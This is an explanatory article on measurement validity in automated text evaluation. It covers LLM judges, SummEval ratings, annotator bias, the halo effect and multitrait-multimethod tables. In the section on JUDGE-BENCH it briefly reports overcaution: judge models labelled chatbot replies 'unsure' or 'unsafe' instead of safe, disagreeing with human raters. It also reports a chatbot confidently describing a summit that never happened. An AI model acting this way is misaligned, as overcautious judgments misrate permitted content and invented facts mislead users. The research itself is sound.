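# When an automated evaluator scores a different quality from the one human annotators judged

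## What it means for an evaluator to score the wrong quality

An automated evaluator is a program that scores text in place of a human reader. Researchers use them to compare summarisation and translation systems, to rank chatbots and to supply the training signal for language models, because human ratings are slow and expensive. They usually justify trusting an evaluator by showing that its scores agree with human ratings on a sample of texts. But the scores can agree with those ratings even when they reflect a different quality from the one they are named after.

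Suppose two systems answer a question about the fall of the Berlin Wall. One writes: "The Berlin Wall fell on the evening of 9 November 1991, after a muddled press conference sent crowds to the border crossings." The other writes: "Wall in Berlin, it fall 1989, in November the 9." Only the second answer is correct, since the first has the wrong year. But an evaluator that reports "accuracy" on a five-point scale gives the first answer 4.2 and the second 1.8. Those scores would be about right for fluency.

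An evaluator may be a formula, a metric trained on human ratings, or a language model. ROUGE, for instance, is a formula that counts the word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted with criteria to score or compare texts. A criterion is a named quality that a rater or evaluator has to score, and a construct is the underlying quality that the score should reflect. A criterion mismatch occurs when the scores reflect a different quality from the criterion, as in the Berlin Wall case, where the criterion is accuracy but the scores seem to reflect something much closer to fluency.

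Fluency is how grammatical and natural a text is, whatever it claims. Factual accuracy is whether its claims are true. Faithfulness is whether a text stays within what its source supports, so a summary that copies a newspaper's mistake is faithful but inaccurate. Reliability is how consistent the scores are when the same thing is measured repeatedly, and construct validity is how well a score reflects the quality people say it measures. Meta-evaluation means testing evaluators, usually by comparing their scores with human ones.

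Meta-evaluation mostly uses two kinds of statistic, correlation and chance-corrected agreement. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 to 1. Pearson's correlation uses the sizes of the scores, while Spearman's and Kendall's use only their order. Chance-corrected agreement suits labels such as "correct" and "incorrect". Two raters who each mark 90% of answers correct at random will agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by computing (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which gives those two raters 0. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two raters and to graded scales.

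### Noise, a constant shift and the wrong construct

Disagreement with people can come from three separate faults. The evaluator may be noisy, giving the same answer a 3 today and a 4 tomorrow. It may be uniformly harsh or lenient. Or its scores may follow some other quality. A toy formula holds all three:

score = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × fluency + shift + noise

Here w is the share of the score that comes from fluency, the shift is the same for every text, and the noise is drawn at random around zero on each run. If the well-written answer has 1 for accuracy and 5 for fluency, and the clumsy one has 5 and 1, then with w at 0.8 and no shift, the formula gives 4.2 and 1.8. Averaging a hundred runs cuts the noise to a tenth, because the spread of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs. Averaging doesn't change the shift or w, so the averages settle on 4.2 and 1.8, and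 the less accurate answer still wrongly ranks higher, now with smaller error bars.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, make the same point with height. If you measure someone repeatedly with an accurate ruler, the average converges on their true height. Averaging the heights people state on dating websites may not give the true value, because both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Errors like these distort comparisons between groups no matter how much data is collected.

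LLM judges' scores are noisy enough to matter. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a 95% margin of error of ±1.2 points for a single score on a ten-point scale. It recommends repeated trials to address this noise, but different remedies for order effects and for dependence on the choice of judge.

A shift becomes visible when several judges score the same texts. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, Mistral-Large-3 gave a mean faithfulness score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini 0.823, and scores differed between judges two to four times as much as between ten runs of one judge. Correlation cannot detect a shift at all, since adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists for which the correct marks were certain.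 The judge's totals correlated with the correct totals at 0.921 and still ran 0.46 items too high on average. It credited 10.4% of the missing items and rejected 0.1% of those present, so a pass mark applied to its scores lets through too many answers. (Even this shift is not perfectly constant: five of the 130 checklist lines held 25 of the 85 errors.)

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) prove that adding questions or sampled answers to a benchmark does not shrink judge offsets. Rotating a panel of judges across the questions cancels each judge's average offset from the panel, but not any bias that the whole panel shares. Their data also suggest that judges differ in more than how harsh or lenient they are. If a judge shifted every score by the same amount, the shift would not affect how it ranked the models. Yet on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn chat questions, GPT-5.2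 scored itself above Gemini 3 Flash (8.67 to 8.20), while Gemini scored itself above GPT-5.2 (9.88 to 9.71). The difference between the two judges must therefore depend partly on the text or on which model wrote it.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes an LLM judge that was used to measure hallucination but counted mentions of errors, including correct reports of them. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. The judge flagged every statement that contradicted the true facts. When the agents could read each other's full output, the measured hallucination rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which looked like an error spreading through the team. Rodrigues then had three other judges separate values that an output asserted from values it reported as someone else's claim.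 The rate for asserted values changed by −0.021, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of 50 outputs from the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another agent or source.

Better judges would not have helped, because the three new ones reproduced most of the original rise when Rodrigues used mentions as the scoring criterion. Humans have not yet checked the relabelling, and some follow-up runs showed a small rise in asserted errors, so the exact size of the effect is not yet known.

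A single correlation with human ratings is not enough to distinguish these situations. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, restate an old result from test theory that the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If evaluator and human labels each have a reliability of 0.6, the ceiling is 0.6. An observed correlation of 0.6 may therefore come from a noisy evaluator of the right construct, or from a noise-free evaluator of another quality that correlates with the right one at about 0.77. Averaging many runs would raise the noisy evaluator's correlation towards 0.77 and leave the other's at 0.6, so repetition is a simple way to distinguish the two cases even when it doesn't fix the problem.

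High reliability doesn't show that an evaluator is scoring the right quality either. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven LLM judges whether scientific claims overreached their evidence. The verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed under only 31.9% of the edits that altered how far the claim reached.

### From psychological tests to language models

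Psychologists faced this problem first. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what investigators should establish about a test before publishing it. For traits such as anxiety, there is no definitive outside measure to check a test against, so the committee introduced the term "construct validity". Cronbach and Meehl turned the term into a method in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), where they wrote that the investigator's problem is "What constructs account for variance in test performance?"

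"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweat, but it is weak evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because a test of academic ambition might produce the same figure. Further correlations help, such as 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. The test is also almost unrelated to social class, vocational aim and value-orientation, which makes it fairly safe to reject the ambition explanation.

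Cronbach and Meehl also did not treat the outside measure as the truth. (They call it the "criterion", a different use of the word from the one above.) A psychiatrist might rate a patient as having "compulsive rigidity" because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and they saw no reason to trust that rating over a test score. People accepted thermometers partly because the readings agreed with their sense of hot and cold, but thermometers later replaced that sense as the standard. So when an evaluator and a human rater disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong.

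Jacobs and Wallach brought this framework into machine learning through work on fairness. One of their examples is a model that selected US patients for extra medical support by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs, because costs also reflect access to care. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black.

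Two of the seven aspects of validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe matter most for evaluators. Convergent validity means that a score correlates with already validated measures of the same construct. Discriminant validity means that scores for different constructs can differ when the constructs do. Researchers often check this with a table of correlations between criteria. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) have since argued in *Position* that the evaluation of generative AI as a whole is the kind of measurement problem social scientists know.

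In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue against LLM judges. From a reading of commonly cited papers, they conclude that the early case for these judges rested mainly on convergent validity, meaning that their scores correlated with human ratings, but nobody had shown that those ratings were valid. The objection seems logically right to me, though how much it weakens the case for LLM judges depends on the labels.

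### Agreement depends on the property

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues tested how far a model's agreement with human raters on one quality extends to others. Their benchmark, JUDGE-BENCH, gathers 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-rated items. They ran 11 language models on it, mostly with the instructions the human raters had received. GPT-4o's results ranged from worse than chance to near or above the human ceiling, which is an estimate of how well one human rater agrees with the pooled ratings.

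| What people judged | Dataset | GPT-4o | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of one-sentence news summaries | QAGS | κ = 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Whether an output follows its instruction | LLMBar, natural | κ = 0.84 | not available |
| The same, with outputs built to fool evaluators | LLMBar, adversarial | κ = 0.58 | not available |
| Safety of chatbot replies | DICES-990 | κ = −0.24 | 0.27 |
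| Quality of generated recipes | Recipe-generation | ρ = 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Quality of conversational replies | Topical Chat | ρ = 0.26 | 0.56 |

The figure for safety was negative because the models preferred "unsure" or "unsafe" to calling anything safe, so the score reflected their own caution. On graded ratings, all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features. They add that people and models may agree simply because they share biases. The models date from 2024, so the individual figures are a poor guide to the judges of late 2026. The results still support testing a judge on each new property, even if it has passed a test on another.

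### The SummEval dataset

Much of the research on mismatches uses one collection of human ratings. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, took 100 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail corpus and the summaries that 16 systems had written of each, 1,600 in all. Three experts and five crowd workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- coherence, how well the sentences build into an organised whole
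- consistency, whether the article supports every statement (faithfulness, in the terms used above)
- fluency, the quality of the individual sentences
- relevance, whether the summary selects the important content

The experts had all written about summarisation. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after they revisited their largest disagreements with each other's scores in view. The crowd workers' agreement was 0.49. Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation close to 0 between the two groups' average scores.

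The dataset contains a real example similar to the Berlin Wall case. Two systems summarised a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. One summary reads smoothly but describes the incident as "caught on a manhole cover", and the experts gave it 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. The other repeats a word ("caught on camera camera camera") but is faithful to the article, and the experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. The crowd workers gave the smooth, unfaithful summary the higher consistency score, 3.4 against 3.2.

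### Where a mismatch can enter

The written definition of a quality is the earliest point at which an evaluator can diverge from the annotators. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three papers that tested LLM judges on SummEval's fluency ratings. One paper used the original definition but added a confusing reference to "disfluency", one wrote its own definition, and one gave none. In the travel-planning case, the judge followed an instruction to flag any incompatible statement, and the fault lay in that instruction.

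Human labels can also reflect the wrong quality. An evaluator that perfectly reproduced the crowd workers' consistency scores would rank the summary with the invented detail higher, and that ranking would improve its result in a meta-evaluation against those scores.

Even when the definitions and labels are sound, the evaluator can score the wrong quality. A ROUGE score barely changes when a summary gives the wrong year, because the year is one word among many. An evaluator can also lack the information it needs. Without the source article or a reliable record of the date, even a capable judge has to rely on prior knowledge or on how plausible the prose sounds.

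An evaluator's correlation with human ratings depends partly on which outputs are compared. If the fluent texts in a test set are also the accurate ones, an evaluator that scores fluency will correlate well with human ratings of accuracy. Most systems in SummEval averaged above 4.6 out of 5 on both fluency and consistency, which leaves few texts on which the two differ. Reliability figures also depend on the test set. In simulations with a fixed judge error rate of 4.72%, Zhu moved a standard reliability coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how widely the answers differed in quality. People's criteria can also shift as they grade outputs, a problem known as criteria drift.

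## What the human labels record

Human labels can record a different quality from the one they are named after. This can happen because people define the same word differently, or because annotators share a definition but judge whatever is easiest to see.

### One word, several definitions

In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (2020), Howcroft, Belz and colleagues surveyed how researchers use human ratings of generated text, and called for standardised definitions in the subtitle. According to *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), the survey found that researchers varied widely in the criteria they chose and in how they collected the ratings.

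Annotators can interpret the same written definition in different ways. SummEval's definition of fluency rules out "formatting problems, capitalization errors or obviously ungrammatical sentences" and then adds "that make the text difficult to read". The added words may apply to all three faults or only to the last. The summaries in the dataset are all in lower case, so an annotator who counts every capitalisation error will mark every summary down, while one who counts only those that make the text hard to read will ignore the missing capitals.

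In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave this definition, word for word, to two LLM judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters. The judges scored the 1,600 summaries on one criterion at a time. On a test set of 320 summaries, Krippendorff's alpha between each judge and the median expert rating ranged from 0.480 to 0.639 for coherence, consistency and relevance. For fluency, it was −0.419 for Gemma and −0.106 for Qwen. The table gives alphas for the whole dataset. Its last column shows how well one expert agrees with the median of the other two, averaged over the three experts.

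| Criterion | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Crowd workers | One expert against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.516 | 0.557 | 0.02 | 0.601 |
| Consistency | 0.648 | 0.546 | −0.35 | 0.749 |
| Fluency | −0.379 | −0.192 | −0.39 | 0.571 |
| Relevance | 0.472 | 0.509 | 0.06 | 0.416 |

A judge can get a strongly negative alpha merely by scoring more harshly than the experts, and the judges here did not rank the summaries backwards. Suppose experts give every summary a 5 and a judge gives every summary a 3. To calculate alpha, divide how often the two disagree about the same summary by how often two scores drawn at random from all the scores would differ, then subtract the result from one. The experts and the judge disagree every time, while two randomly drawn scores differ about half the time, so alpha is 1 − 1/0.5, or about −1.

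Fluency showed a similar pattern. The median expert rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries. Gemma matched it on 13% of them and Qwen on 25%, and when the judges disagreed with the experts they usually scored lower. Before rounding, the judges' scores still tended to rise with the experts', with Kendall correlations of 0.251 and 0.299. These are low, but so many expert ratings are tied at 5 that even a judge that ordered the summaries perfectly, with no ties of its own, would reach only about 0.5. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the judges scoring lower overall, which can't be distinguished from scoring the wrong quality using alpha alone.

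### Do the missing capitals explain it?

Haldar and colleagues suggest that their own scoring rubric may have contributed. They added descriptions of the five score levels to SummEval's definition, and the top level allows no formatting problems "of any kind". This is stricter than the definition because it drops the condition about readability. A judge that applies it literally cannot give a 5 to any lowercase summary. The experts worked from the definition without this rubric and gave most of the summaries a 5.

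The explanation fits the pattern, since a fault shared by every summary would lower all the scores without reordering them. But Haldar and colleagues did not test it by restoring the capitals or removing the formatting clause. It also does little to explain the crowd workers' scores, which were almost as far from the experts' on consistency as on fluency, though capitals have no bearing on whether an article supports a summary. The crowd workers most often gave a 4 on every criterion, which would produce a mismatch wherever the experts mostly gave 5s.

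There is also evidence that LLM judges mark these summaries down without being told to look at formatting. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) asked six models only whether the sentences were well written and grammatically correct. The table shows the percentage of fluency scores at each level for the experts and three of the models. The rows marked "with examples" used prompts that also included four randomly chosen items with their human ratings.

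| Who scored | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 16 | 77 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with examples | 0 | 0 | 17 | 21 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 9 | 42 | 45 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 0 | 1 | 11 | 30 | 58 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 59 | 37 |

So the strict rubric can't be the whole cause. Lower case still might be, because a model may score missing capitals as bad grammar whether or not the prompt mentions them. The systems that wrote the SummEval summaries also left other formatting errors, such as stray spaces before full stops. Rescoring the same summaries with normal capitals and spacing would largely settle whether formatting is the cause, and would take little work.

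Adding the examples moved the models a long way towards the experts. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from giving no 5s for fluency to giving 62%, and on consistency its share of 5s rose from 18% to 74%, against 89% for the experts. Its correlation with the experts across SummEval rose from 0.42 to 0.57, while asking it to reason step by step raised the figure only to 0.49. (The correlation covers all four criteria, so part of the rise may come from lifting fluency and consistency scores relative to the other two.)

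It is less clear whether the models learned from the examples what the experts meant by fluency, or only that the experts usually gave a 5. A model can do well just by matching the distribution of scores. Calderon and colleagues propose a test that leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining annotators about as well as the omitted person does, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. Mistral 7B was the only model to pass on consistency. It gave 97% of summaries a 5, and its correlation with the experts was 0.10. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass too, and suggest giving more weight to the rarer ratings.

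### What the judges' scores left out

Haldar and colleagues also measured how closely the criteria were related by computing alpha between each pair as if they were two raters. For the crowd workers, every pair was between 0.36 and 0.57, which is close to scoring one general quality four times. In the experts' ratings, consistency went with fluency (0.43) and coherence with relevance (0.52). Gemma's strongest pair was coherence and fluency (0.53), while its alpha for consistency and fluency was −0.42. Qwen's consistency scores did not group with its other three criteria, which were weakly related to each other (0.23 to 0.28).

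The judges therefore distinguish the criteria more than the crowd workers did, but group them differently from the experts. I would not read too much into the exact groupings, since alpha counts a difference in level as disagreement here too. Gemma gave high scores for consistency and low ones for fluency, which alone would push the alpha for this pair below zero.

Haldar and colleagues mainly asked whether the judges' internal states held information about quality that their scores did not. They recorded each model's internal state at a layer near the end of the network, just before it gave a score. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites the state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each criterion, they kept the 42 to 87 features that were disproportionately active on summaries the experts had rated either high or low. They trained a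 probe, a simple classifier that predicts the expert rating from those features, on 1,280 summaries and tested it on the other 320.

For fluency, the probes reached an alpha of 0.558 for Gemma and 0.600 for Qwen, about the level at which one expert agrees with the other two. The probes beat the judges' own scores in seven of the eight combinations of model and criterion, although the margins on relevance were too small to distinguish from noise. The exception was Gemma on consistency, where the judge's own score did better (0.639 against 0.557).

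This comparison favours the probes, which were trained on expert ratings, while the judges were given none. Haldar and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of classifier on only the probabilities that each judge assigned to the scores 1 to 5. On fluency, this reached 0.380 for Gemma and 0.392 for Qwen, closing about 82% and 71% of the gap between the original scores and the probes. So most of the judges' apparent failure on fluency came from not using the experts' scale. The remaining difference of about 0.2 suggests that the judges' internal states contained something that their output lacked.

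A third classifier used 13 surface properties of the summaries, including length, repeated word pairs and the share of capital letters. It scored −0.072 on fluency and at most 0.138 on any criterion, so these properties do not account for the experts' labels, at least in a simple model.

There is also some evidence that the judges applied the criteria separately. When Haldar and colleagues selected features on two halves of the data, the sets for the same criterion overlapped by 86% in Gemma and 83% in Qwen, while sets for different criteria overlapped by 62% and 40%. In seven of eight cases, more features marked low-rated summaries than high-rated ones. This may be partly an artefact, because the experts rated far more summaries high than low on three of the four criteria, which makes it easier for a feature that marks flaws to pass the selection test.

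These results don't show that the judges had assessed fluency but left it out of their scores, because a probe can find information that a model never uses when it scores. Summaries from the same systems appear in both the training and test sets, so a probe could partly be detecting which system wrote a summary. Features chosen for one criterion did better than features pooled across all four, which counts against this explanation. Automatic descriptions of Gemma's selected features mostly concern numbers, code and unrelated topics, and only 13% contain a word connected with summary quality. The probes were trained on the experts' ratings, so they reproduce the experts' interpretation of "fluency", including whatever the experts chose to overlook.

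### Judging what is easy to see

A clear definition does not help if annotators skip the check it requires. They can judge fluency just by reading an answer, but finding a factual error may take several minutes and a search engine. Hosking and colleagues studied this problem in 2023 with the chatbots of the time. Their experiment is mainly about the people who read the answers, so it remains relevant even though the models are long out of date.

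Hosking and colleagues had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some answers cautious and others assertive, and other instructions varied the complexity of the language. Crowd workers then marked each answer for seven kinds of error. Because the instructions could also change how many errors the models made, the researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

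| Tone of the answers | Crowd workers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the crowd workers reported fewer factual errors while the closer check found more. The error rate the workers reported was more than half the rate the check found for cautious answers, but about a tenth of it for assertive ones. Faithfulness errors followed a similar pattern. For assertive answers, the workers reported a rate of 2.6% and the closer check found 19.3%.

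The annotators' working conditions may have been at fault, but not their instructions, which told them to judge factuality whatever the prompt said and to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Annotators earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour. This implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, and few people could verify a page of claims that quickly.

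The checked sample is small. Its percentages are consistent with 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones, so it is uncertain how much the true error rate rose with assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues also say that their marks are not strictly unbiased. They noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap for assertive answers is too large for sampling error alone to explain.

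An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that inattention isn't the full explanation. Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but should have been no less true than any others. The crowd workers rated them lower more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly paying attention. But they also marked them as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions. A poor overall impression seems to have affected their ratings on unrelated criteria.

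The effect also appears in overall ratings, which developers often use to train models. In the same work, a separate group of annotators rated the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5. Factual and faithfulness errors lowered these ratings far less than refusals did. In the experiment on tone, assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, although this doesn't show which caused the other.

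Newer evidence supports this less directly. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academic evaluators assessed answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They often confused correctness with relevance, consistency and other criteria, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. When prompted about a summit on AI and democracy that never took place, Gemini described its outcomes and cited credible sources on related topics. Such an answer looks well researched unless someone checks whether the event happened. The study had three evaluators and mainly qualitative results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

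Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, used a larger sample but varied the description of a model rather than its writing. They overstated, understated or accurately described the model's ability to 162 people, who then completed three tasks with it. Changes in how useful and intelligent people found the model did not depend detectably on the quality of the work they produced with it (coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11). They did depend on whether the model had met expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and on how confident people had become in working with it (0.47 and 0.36). These results are not evidence about whether people miss errors in fluent text, but they suggest that a rating of a model's usefulness, even after hands-on use, can reflect something other than the quality of the work.

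### When more than one rating is defensible

Sometimes a careful annotator would accept two different ratings of the same text. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Unlike ordinary disagreement, it can arise within one person. Someone rating a well-written lowercase summary might think 5 is right if capitals don't matter and 3 if they do. The form has room for only one number, so the other goes unrecorded.

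This loss can't be repaired afterwards. Suppose ten people have to label a comment as toxic or not toxic, and they split five to five. Five may be sure it is toxic and five sure it isn't, or all ten may think either answer is reasonable and pick one at random. The labels are the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, one can recover the full sets of acceptable answers from single choices only if the task is fully specified. This means that raters have instructions for cases where more than one answer fits, such as a "maybe" option with a rule for when to use it.

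People and LLM judges may also settle such cases differently, and this can change which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight models on 11 rating tasks. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when they compared single choices. When they compared full sets of acceptable answers, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's consistency with human decisions was 30% worse. On SummEval's fluency ratings, one common measure of agreement ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 0.28 to the error in estimating the share of fluent summaries.

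The main weakness is that Guerdan and colleagues collected sets of acceptable answers from the models but not from people. They simulated the human sets from existing labels, under a range of assumptions about how often a rater who chose one answer would also have accepted another. The results therefore show how much the rankings could change, but how much they do change with real annotators is still unknown.

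### Should expert labels be the standard?

Calderon and colleagues recommend expert annotators whenever possible, and the case for them is strong when the quality being judged is factual accuracy or faithfulness. An expert who has checked a claim against the source can point to the sentence that contradicts it, and others can check that sentence too. The label is credible because of that evidence, and only indirectly because of the expert's qualifications, so a label is much less credible when the expert judges from memory in two minutes.

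Fluency is harder to judge because there is no record to check it against. SummEval's experts may have been so used to lowercase output from their own research that they stopped noticing it, while a newspaper's readers would probably notice at once. If the score is supposed to predict how those readers will react, the experts may be the wrong annotators. SummEval's crowd workers are not an obvious replacement, since they barely distinguished fluency from the other criteria.

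Agreement among experts doesn't establish what their labels record either. In SummEval, the final agreement figure is partly due to the experts having seen each other's scores. On relevance, one expert's agreement with the median of the other two averages 0.416, which is lower than either automated judge's agreement with the median of all three. This comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because a median of three is less noisy than a median of two and so easier to match. Even so, it would be odd to treat a judge's remaining disagreement on relevance as error when the experts disagree with each other about as much.

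How to label a borderline case sometimes depends on what the label is for. Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever uses the scores should choose how to resolve such cases. A content moderator may want to remove a comment if any reasonable reading makes it toxic, while a researcher estimating how common toxicity is may not want to count it. For offensive language, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to minority opinions, since the only annotator to recognise an insult may be the one from the group it targets.

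### Checking the labels

The easiest check is to compare how the annotators' instructions, the judge's prompt, and the final report each define the quality being scored. For fluency in SummEval, this would have shown that the experts' definition tied faults to readability, that Haldar and colleagues added a top level without that condition, and that Calderon and colleagues left out formatting. Such differences are easy to miss from reading the definitions alone, so it helps to try each one on a few awkward texts, such as a lowercase summary or one that repeats a word. If the definitions lead to different scores, the instructions need a rule for that case. Where a rule is impossible, Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters for every answer they would accept. If single-choice labels already exist, collecting both kinds of answer for a small subset recovers much of the missing information,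 and 100 items were enough in their simulations.

For factual accuracy and faithfulness, experts should re-mark a sample with the sources open and the original labels hidden. The sample should include plenty of texts that the original annotators passed as correct, because those are where missed errors will be. It should also include enough assertive and enough cautious texts to estimate a miss rate for each, since Hosking and colleagues found such different gaps for the two. If experts find errors in 20 of 100 assertive texts that annotators had passed, the 95% interval for the true rate is roughly 13% to 29%. That is imprecise, but enough to show that the labels are not a sound standard for accuracy. Including both early and late items from the original annotation helps to catch annotators who changed their standards while grading.

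Comparing expert with crowd labels takes more than one statistic. A low alpha with a high rank correlation suggests that the groups order the texts similarly but use the scale differently, which rescaling can correct. If the rank correlation is also low, the groups may be judging different qualities, or one group may be noisy. Repeated ratings can help tell which. Someone should then read the texts on which expert and crowd scores differ most. In SummEval, these would include the clumsy but faithful summary of the manhole story.

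## Scores for different criteria that rise and fall together

Annotators often let their general opinion of a text affect every score they give it, which psychologists call the halo effect. Hosking's crowd workers, for example, marked irrelevant answers as less factual. An LLM judge's scores can follow the same pattern. If a summary seems good overall, it gets high marks for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, so all four columns in the results table may report the same measurement.

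Finding this problem requires looking at the correlations between different criteria, because checking each score against the human rating of the same name doesn't expose it. Suppose a judge scores only overall quality and reports that score under four criteria. If people's ratings on each criterion correlate at 0.7 with overall quality, all four of the judge's scores will correlate at 0.7 with their human counterparts, and all four will appear to be validated.

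### Why a high correlation may be genuine

In 1920, the psychologist E. L. Thorndike described the halo effect in ratings of people. In one of his examples, ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which he thought unreasonably high. But Campbell and Fiske (1959) pointed out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that he had only common sense as a basis for judging what the correlation should have been.

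Good texts are often good in several ways. A strong summarisation system will usually beat a weak one on most criteria, and a garbled sentence can be both hard to read and false. A correlation of 0.7 between coherence and relevance scores might therefore come from a halo effect, or it might describe the summaries correctly. Common sense is a poor guide to which explanation is right, and one rater's scores cannot settle it. Campbell and Fiske argued that telling them apart requires measuring at least two qualities, each in at least two ways.

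### How to read a multitrait-multimethod table

Campbell and Fiske called the qualities "traits" and the ways of measuring them "methods". Their table has a row and a column for every combination of trait and method, and each cell holds the correlation between two of them. One of their smaller examples comes from Mayo's 1956 study of 166 people. Peers rated each person's intelligence and effort, and Mayo also had objective measures of both. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

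| | Intelligence, peers | Effort, peers | Intelligence, objective | Effort, objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, peers | (0.85) | | | |
| Effort, peers | 0.66 | (0.84) | | |
| Intelligence, objective | 0.46 | 0.29 | | |
| Effort, objective | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.10 | |

The first cells to check are those for the same trait measured by different methods, which are 0.46 for intelligence and 0.40 for effort. These should be clearly above zero and reasonably large. If they are close to zero, the methods are measuring different things, or at least one is too noisy to show whether they measure the same thing.

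Two measures of the same trait taken by different methods should correlate more strongly than two measures that differ in both trait and method, because the first pair has a trait in common. Peers' ratings of intelligence fail this check. They correlate at 0.46 with objective intelligence, but also at 0.46 with objective effort, so the first correlation is not evidence that peers were judging intelligence in particular. Campbell and Fiske thought this requirement almost too obvious to state, but found that published tests frequently failed it.

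The same-trait correlations, 0.46 and 0.40, should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method, but for the peer ratings that correlation is 0.66. Much of what the ratings captured therefore came from the peers' general view of a person. A real tendency for intelligent people to try harder is unlikely to explain the 0.66, because the objective measures of intelligence and effort correlate at only 0.10.

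A table with three or more traits allows another check. The pairs of traits that correlate most strongly under one method should also do so under the others. If they don't, the methods may be dividing up the qualities differently, even if each one separates them. Mayo's table has only one pair of traits, so the check doesn't apply.

The check that compares same-trait correlations with zero tests convergent validity, and the other three test discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found few complete tables in the psychological literature, and most of those gave poor results. In one from 1934, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but none correlated above 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait.

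### A GPT-4 judge on SummEval

Xiao and colleagues built such a table for SummEval, with the experts as one method and LLM judges as others. The judges used G-Eval, which prompts a GPT model to score a text on one criterion. The figures are Kendall correlations between average scores for 17 summarisation systems, one more than in the usual version of the dataset. Each column shows the criterion GPT-4 was prompted to score, and bold marks the cells where the two criteria have the same name.

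| Expert rating | GPT-4, coherence | GPT-4, consistency | GPT-4, fluency | GPT-4, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | **0.65** | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | 0.62 | **0.72** | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.75 | 0.47 | **0.60** | 0.71 |
| Relevance | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 | **0.76** |

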